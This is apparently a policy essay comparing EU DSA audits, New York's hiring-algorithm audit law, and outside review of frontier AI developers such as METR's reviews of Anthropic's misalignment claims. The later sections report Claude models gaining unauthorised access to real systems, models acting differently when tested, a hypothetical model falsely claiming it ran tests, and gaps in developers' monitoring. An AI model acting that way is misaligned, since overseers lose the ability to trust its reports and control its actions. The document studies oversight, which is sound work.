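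For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who lacks evidence can decline to reach one. If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The platform then publishes the audit and a report on how it responded.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG itself audits some of these platforms.

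| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Most services passed on most duties but failed overall, because a few failed duties are enough to make the overall opinion negative. KPMG describes the change between rounds as a steady improvement, but the percentages for individual duties exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives a negative conclusion one year and none the next, the figures improve even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four new services.

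Services began publishing the third round in November 2026, and some reports are still missing.

The Commission enforces the Act separately. By KPMG's count, it had sent 58 requests for information by January 2026, which led to 15 investigations. Two of these had ended in binding commitments and one in a €120 million fine against X. Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, reports that the Commission later fined the marketplace Temu €200 million and, on 20 July 2026, its rival AliExpress €550 million for failing to deal adequately with unsafe and counterfeit goods.

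### Who decides whether the law applies

New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Two employers can therefore use the same tool on similar applicants, and only one of them may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its use of a tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

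*Null Compliance* proposes that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. The city could also require employers to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why they don't need one, so that filing neither would itself be a breach.

The EU's remedy is to have the Commission decide which services are large enough to require audits and publish the list. Companies can challenge its decisions in court. Peers reports that Amazon and Zalando lost such cases in the EU's General Court and have appealed. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, so the audits will extend to an AI assistant.

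A size threshold would miss many agents. The kitchen shop would fall below it, even if its supplier provides the same refund agent to 1,000 other shops. It would make more sense to define coverage by function, such as by including every agent that can approve a refund. A shop could not then escape the rule by claiming that its staff have the final say.

### Complaints from people who cannot see the tool

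New York relies on complaints, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone whether the employer should have had it audited. Even people who try to complain may have trouble doing so. Employsome, an employment website, reports that the Comptroller found problems with 75% of test calls to the city's 311 helpline.

The Comptroller's recommendations would move the city towards looking for breaches itself. *Null Compliance* notes that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, which limits what it can do unless the law changes. But reading companies' websites needs no special power, and the gap between 17 potential breaches and one suggests that reading them more carefully would help.

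The Commission can demand information without waiting for a complaint. About a quarter of its 58 requests led to an investigation, although it presumably sent them to platforms it already suspected. A regulator of agents could likewise request records from shops whose agents behaved oddly in random tests.

### Platforms choose and pay their auditors

Under the EU's rules, the platform hires its own auditor. It follows set steps to verify that the auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Article 37 bars fees that depend on the result and limits a firm to ten consecutive years with the same platform, but an auditor that wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient.

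Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold conclusions on any duty the Commission is investigating, and BDO did so for X. There is no evidence that BDO changed its findings to please X, but X could have predicted from the group's published guidance that BDO would say less than FTI.

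*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) mentions rotating audit firms and public funding as neglected alternatives. Rotation would not have helped here, since X was willing to change firms. Stopping the platform from choosing its own auditor is the more important reform.

An experiment in India, which *Null Compliance* cites, tested something close to this. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Measuring a factory's pollution is also much easier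 than auditing a recommendation algorithm.

The EU already has a way to fund such a system, because large platforms pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee. The Commission could add the cost of audits to this fee and assign an audit firm to each platform. It would need enough qualified firms that do no other business with the platform, and these could be hard to find when three firms carry out most of the audits.

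### Duties without a test

New York City's law prescribes a formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that its rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. This is a particular problem because most employers rent their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or how its software works.

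EU law entitles auditors to all relevant data, but the duties they check are vague, such as acting "promptly". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY often used the text of the law as its criterion for Facebook, adding Meta's own definition where one existed. EY therefore checked Facebook partly against Meta's own standards. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

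Auditors also avoided assessing the algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to express any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte.

Solarova and colleagues examined four first-round audit reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a general standard derived from financial auditing. They inspected documents, watched procedures, questioned staff, sought confirmation from outsiders and repeated some steps themselves. These methods suit a system that stays the same between visits. KPMG admitted that it could not tell whether TikTok's user controls had worked throughout the audit period, because it lacked the evidence to assess every change to the recommender system, and TikTok received a worse conclusion as a result. YouTube's auditors wrote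 that the platform sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no accuracy figure, and they reached a positive conclusion. Platforms may therefore look worse when their auditors admit what they could not check.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which give companies and auditors a common benchmark for that duty. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the guidelines. Most of the other duties still lack guidelines, which take time to write.

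Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors test platforms with simulated users. To check the ban on advertising to minors based on profiling, for example, an auditor could create accounts for 16-year-olds who differ only in what they watch. If the accounts consistently received ads that differed by more than chance, the platform would have to explain why. The auditor could repeat the test every week to detect changes between yearly reports. But simulated users may not behave like real ones. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, considers data donated by real people more realistic.

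### Findings a company can ignore

New York employers can have good reasons to hide a bad audit. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500), and the city rarely looks for violations. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.70 could give rejected applicants evidence for a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit, so a lawyer might well advise the employer not to publish the audit.

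*Null Compliance* suggests setting a minimum ratio, even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. It also discusses the lack of a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for employers that publish their results. A minimum alone would give employers with bad results even more reason to hide them, so it would need active enforcement. A safe harbour could last only a few months and require the employer to fix the tool, so that it does not permanently permit discrimination. Illinois has instead banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required notice of AI use since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. New York's audits could provide evidence for a ban like that.

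Negative findings in the EU do not bind the platform either. FTI also audits Pornhub and has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and risk adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, but only the Commission can order a change or impose a fine.

The AliExpress case shows that the Commission can do this without much help from an audit. Albert lists AliExpress among the four services whose first-round auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk because the Commission was investigating. The Commission later fined AliExpress for breaching its systemic-risk duties and gave it until 20 October to submit a plan to fix the problems. The fine came more than a year after the conduct it covered, which ran up to June 2025. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

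Holznagel argues that the Act does not allow auditors to skip duties under investigation, and that an audit would be most useful for these duties. The Commission could settle the matter by stating that auditors must cover them. It could also commit to responding publicly within a fixed time whenever an auditor reaches a negative conclusion on the same duty twice. Meta's housing settlement had a similar trigger for its dispute procedure.

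### What the laws have produced

Despite these problems, both laws have created things that did not exist before. Local Law 144 gave auditors a reason to start businesses and develop methods. The audit company Eticas.ai built software to calculate the required measures, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) presents the company's lessons for other cities and states. Some employers have also changed their practices, including one that told the *Null Compliance* team it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether that made its hiring fairer, because the law doesn't require comparable figures for human recruiters.

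The EU audits have revealed details that platforms had not previously explained. Holznagel learned from Facebook's first audit that the company treats 72 hours as "timely" when handling complaints, and that it starts suspending users for frequently posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, numbers that critics can now argue about. KPMG's comparison also found that 43% of second-round reports were negative on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and to tell them how to appeal.

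Better reporting does not always lead to better conduct. Liberties, a campaign group, compared the platforms' first two sets of risk reports and found no meaningful progress in how the platforms address threats to elections and public debate. Liberties could make that comparison only because the Act forces platforms to publish the reports. Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, has put the risk reports and audits into a searchable public library that an AI assistant can query. New York has no central collection, so anyone following its audits over time has to search employers' websites one by one, as the students did.

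## Outside review of frontier AI developers

Most agents run on language models from a few developers, so one company's training decisions can affect thousands of deployers. Until recently, outsiders could do little more than test finished models and read what the developers published. In 2026 some developers began showing reviewers confidential reports and later gave them access to internal systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done much of this work. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend.

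### Anthropic's claim and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one it used only internally. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating. Its argument combines eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

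In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, using only the report's internal version. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

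The internal version included examples, omitted from the public one, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. They made minor changes in response to its comments but kept their conclusions. The public can read METR's assessment of the withheld examples but cannot check it.

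METR's main reason for agreeing will not last, because developers keep making models more capable. A later model could have the same inclinations as the July models but be more dangerous because it is better at acting on them. An audit that checked only for drift in those inclinations would miss the increase in risk.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it, which relied partly on a small staff survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in the survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

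Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's October review, the company proposes to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic had already engaged the reviewers on narrower terms, so this arrangement did not apply to the October review.

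### What deeper access has revealed

Under a new arrangement, six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic supplies their computers and office space but cannot veto their risk analysis.

The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is meant to make a company act before the risk becomes high, so crossing it matters even if the overall risk is low.

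Deeper access did not give the public more evidence to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted information. The report also lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. These disclosures are much better than unexplained redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledges has several plausible readings.

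Preparing records for an outsider can expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

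Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring about unauthorised access over the internet, which tends to leave web addresses in the transcript. It provides little evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no such trace, such as giving a user a misleading account of finished work.

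### METR's assessment proposal

On 14 October METR proposed a two-part assessment that developers could host. METR would first survey the misbehaviour already recorded in a company's transcripts, then test whether that record understates the risk. It asked for internal transcripts (including those from training), permission to sample from checkpoints, and enough computing capacity to process about 400 million input tokens (words and word fragments) a minute.

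If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens each, a model would need a little over eight days to read them all at METR's proposed rate. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $4.8 million. Reading only the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take just under four hours and cost $92,000. Filtering saves money but limits the search to problems somebody has already thought of. A reviewer could partly make up for this by also reading a random sample of the transcripts the filter rejected.

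The second part of the assessment matters because a short list of incidents could mean that a model behaves well or that the company's monitoring is poor. Suppose a company's monitor has recorded 30 serious cases. Reviewers then test the monitor on 100 transcripts known to contain misbehaviour, and it flags 60. If real cases are about as easy to spot, the true number is closer to 50. If the prepared cases are more obvious than real ones, the true number is higher than 50.

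Audits have limits that better monitoring may not remove. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment. Gans and Holden predict that more frequent audits can deter some violations while making the rest better hidden (US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35878, October 2026).

### Dating a change with checkpoints

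A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Sampling from it means sending it prompts and collecting its answers. A reviewer who has only the released model can find out how it behaves now, but not when it began to behave that way.

Training transcripts show when a behaviour appeared, but the tasks in them usually change as training proceeds. Suppose a coding model starts to claim that it has run tests when it has not, and such claims become common in the fifth week. The model may have changed that week, or it may have received harder tasks that made false claims more likely. Reviewers can distinguish these explanations by giving every checkpoint the same 1,000 tasks. If false claims on those tasks also jump in the fifth week, the model has changed.

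The reviewer could date an abrupt change by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints to search, as with the weekly copies of the refund agent's memory, and then check the developer's records for rewards, data or software altered just before it. Those records would not show an error nobody had noticed, like Google's accidental penalty, so the reviewer should also sample the reward software's inputs. To confirm a cause, the developer could resume training from the last unaffected checkpoint without the suspected reward. That would cost far more than sampling, so it makes sense only for serious changes.

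Checkpoints also preserve behaviour that later training may remove. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. The fourth incident at Anthropic fits this argument, since it involved an early version of a model. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of scheming, also points out that developers may use a model internally long before releasing it. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument for testing earlier checkpoints doesn't depend on who does the testing.

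OpenAI has agreed to some of this access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its November terms, under which METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR could sample relevant checkpoints from that run and read its training transcripts and monitoring records. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

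Apollo's part of the same programme comes closest to an outside check on rewards. A team of six will spend four months testing four of OpenAI's claims, including that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers. Apollo will receive training data and records of changes made during training, and will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and cannot verify it independently, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

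### What state laws require

All of this access is voluntary. Three US states have passed laws on developers of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three very similar apart from the audits that Illinois requires. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and transparency reports about their models, and must send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents.

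| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Report on how behaviour changed between versions | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Disclosure of training rewards | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |

The transparency reports come closest to covering behaviour change. In Illinois, a developer must publish one when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The report summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outside evaluators. Readers could compare the reports on successive models, but the developer does not have to run the same tests on each. California's law has a similar trigger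 and does not define "substantially modified", so the developer must judge whether an update qualifies.

Incident reports cover only extreme behaviour. California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a new model made the kitchen shop's agent grant ten times as many improper refunds, the change would not qualify.

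Anthropic has disclosed some information about training that these laws do not require. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report has sections on exposing models' written reasoning to grading and on training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Other developers could lawfully choose not to disclose such errors.

The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the revenue threshold as $500 million a year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so no one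 else can use an audit as evidence in a lawsuit under it.

These auditors will check whether a developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The developer writes the safety framework that the Act requires it to follow, so the auditor will partly be checking the company against its own standards, as EY did with Facebook. A developer could pass the audit by following its framework even if its evidence against misalignment were as weak as METR judged Anthropic's to be. To make drift auditable, Illinois would also need to require developers to keep dated checkpoints and run a fixed set of tests on each version.

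Federal law could also displace the state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law and add federal duties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

### Confidentiality, security and cost

As with reward disclosures, protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit what reviewers publish. Security is another, because a list of gaps in monitoring could help an attacker. Neither is a reason to keep reviewers out. Where redactions hide the evidence for an important conclusion, a second reviewer from another organisation could examine the same material and publish whether they agree. More people would see the secrets, but the public would not have to rely on one group's judgement.

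Reviewers can also leak information by accident. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A small nonprofit holding the transcripts of several leading developers would be an attractive target.

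This risk is a reason to give reviewers access inside the developer's systems rather than send them copies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that embedded reviewers can see more while working under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. However, the developer controls the reviewers' computers and accounts and can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A law could fix this last problem by giving reviewers a right of access for a set period, with a regulator to settle disputes.

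The cost looks modest for companies of this size, even at $4.8 million for reading every transcript once. Skilled reviewers are probably harder to find than the money, since six people cannot examine every training run at a large developer. They would do better to choose a few runs themselves, without telling the developer in advance, than to review whatever it selects. The developer would then have to keep usable checkpoints and transcripts from all its major runs.

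Outside access has already exposed problems. Reviewers found a counting error in Anthropic's survey and learned from unpublished examples that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared, and the transcripts assembled for METR led to the discovery of a security incident that had been missed. But the kitchen shop can't learn from this work whether a new model will change how its agent handles refunds. METR looks for catastrophic risks, and a model could pass all its tests yet start giving away far too much of a shop's money.
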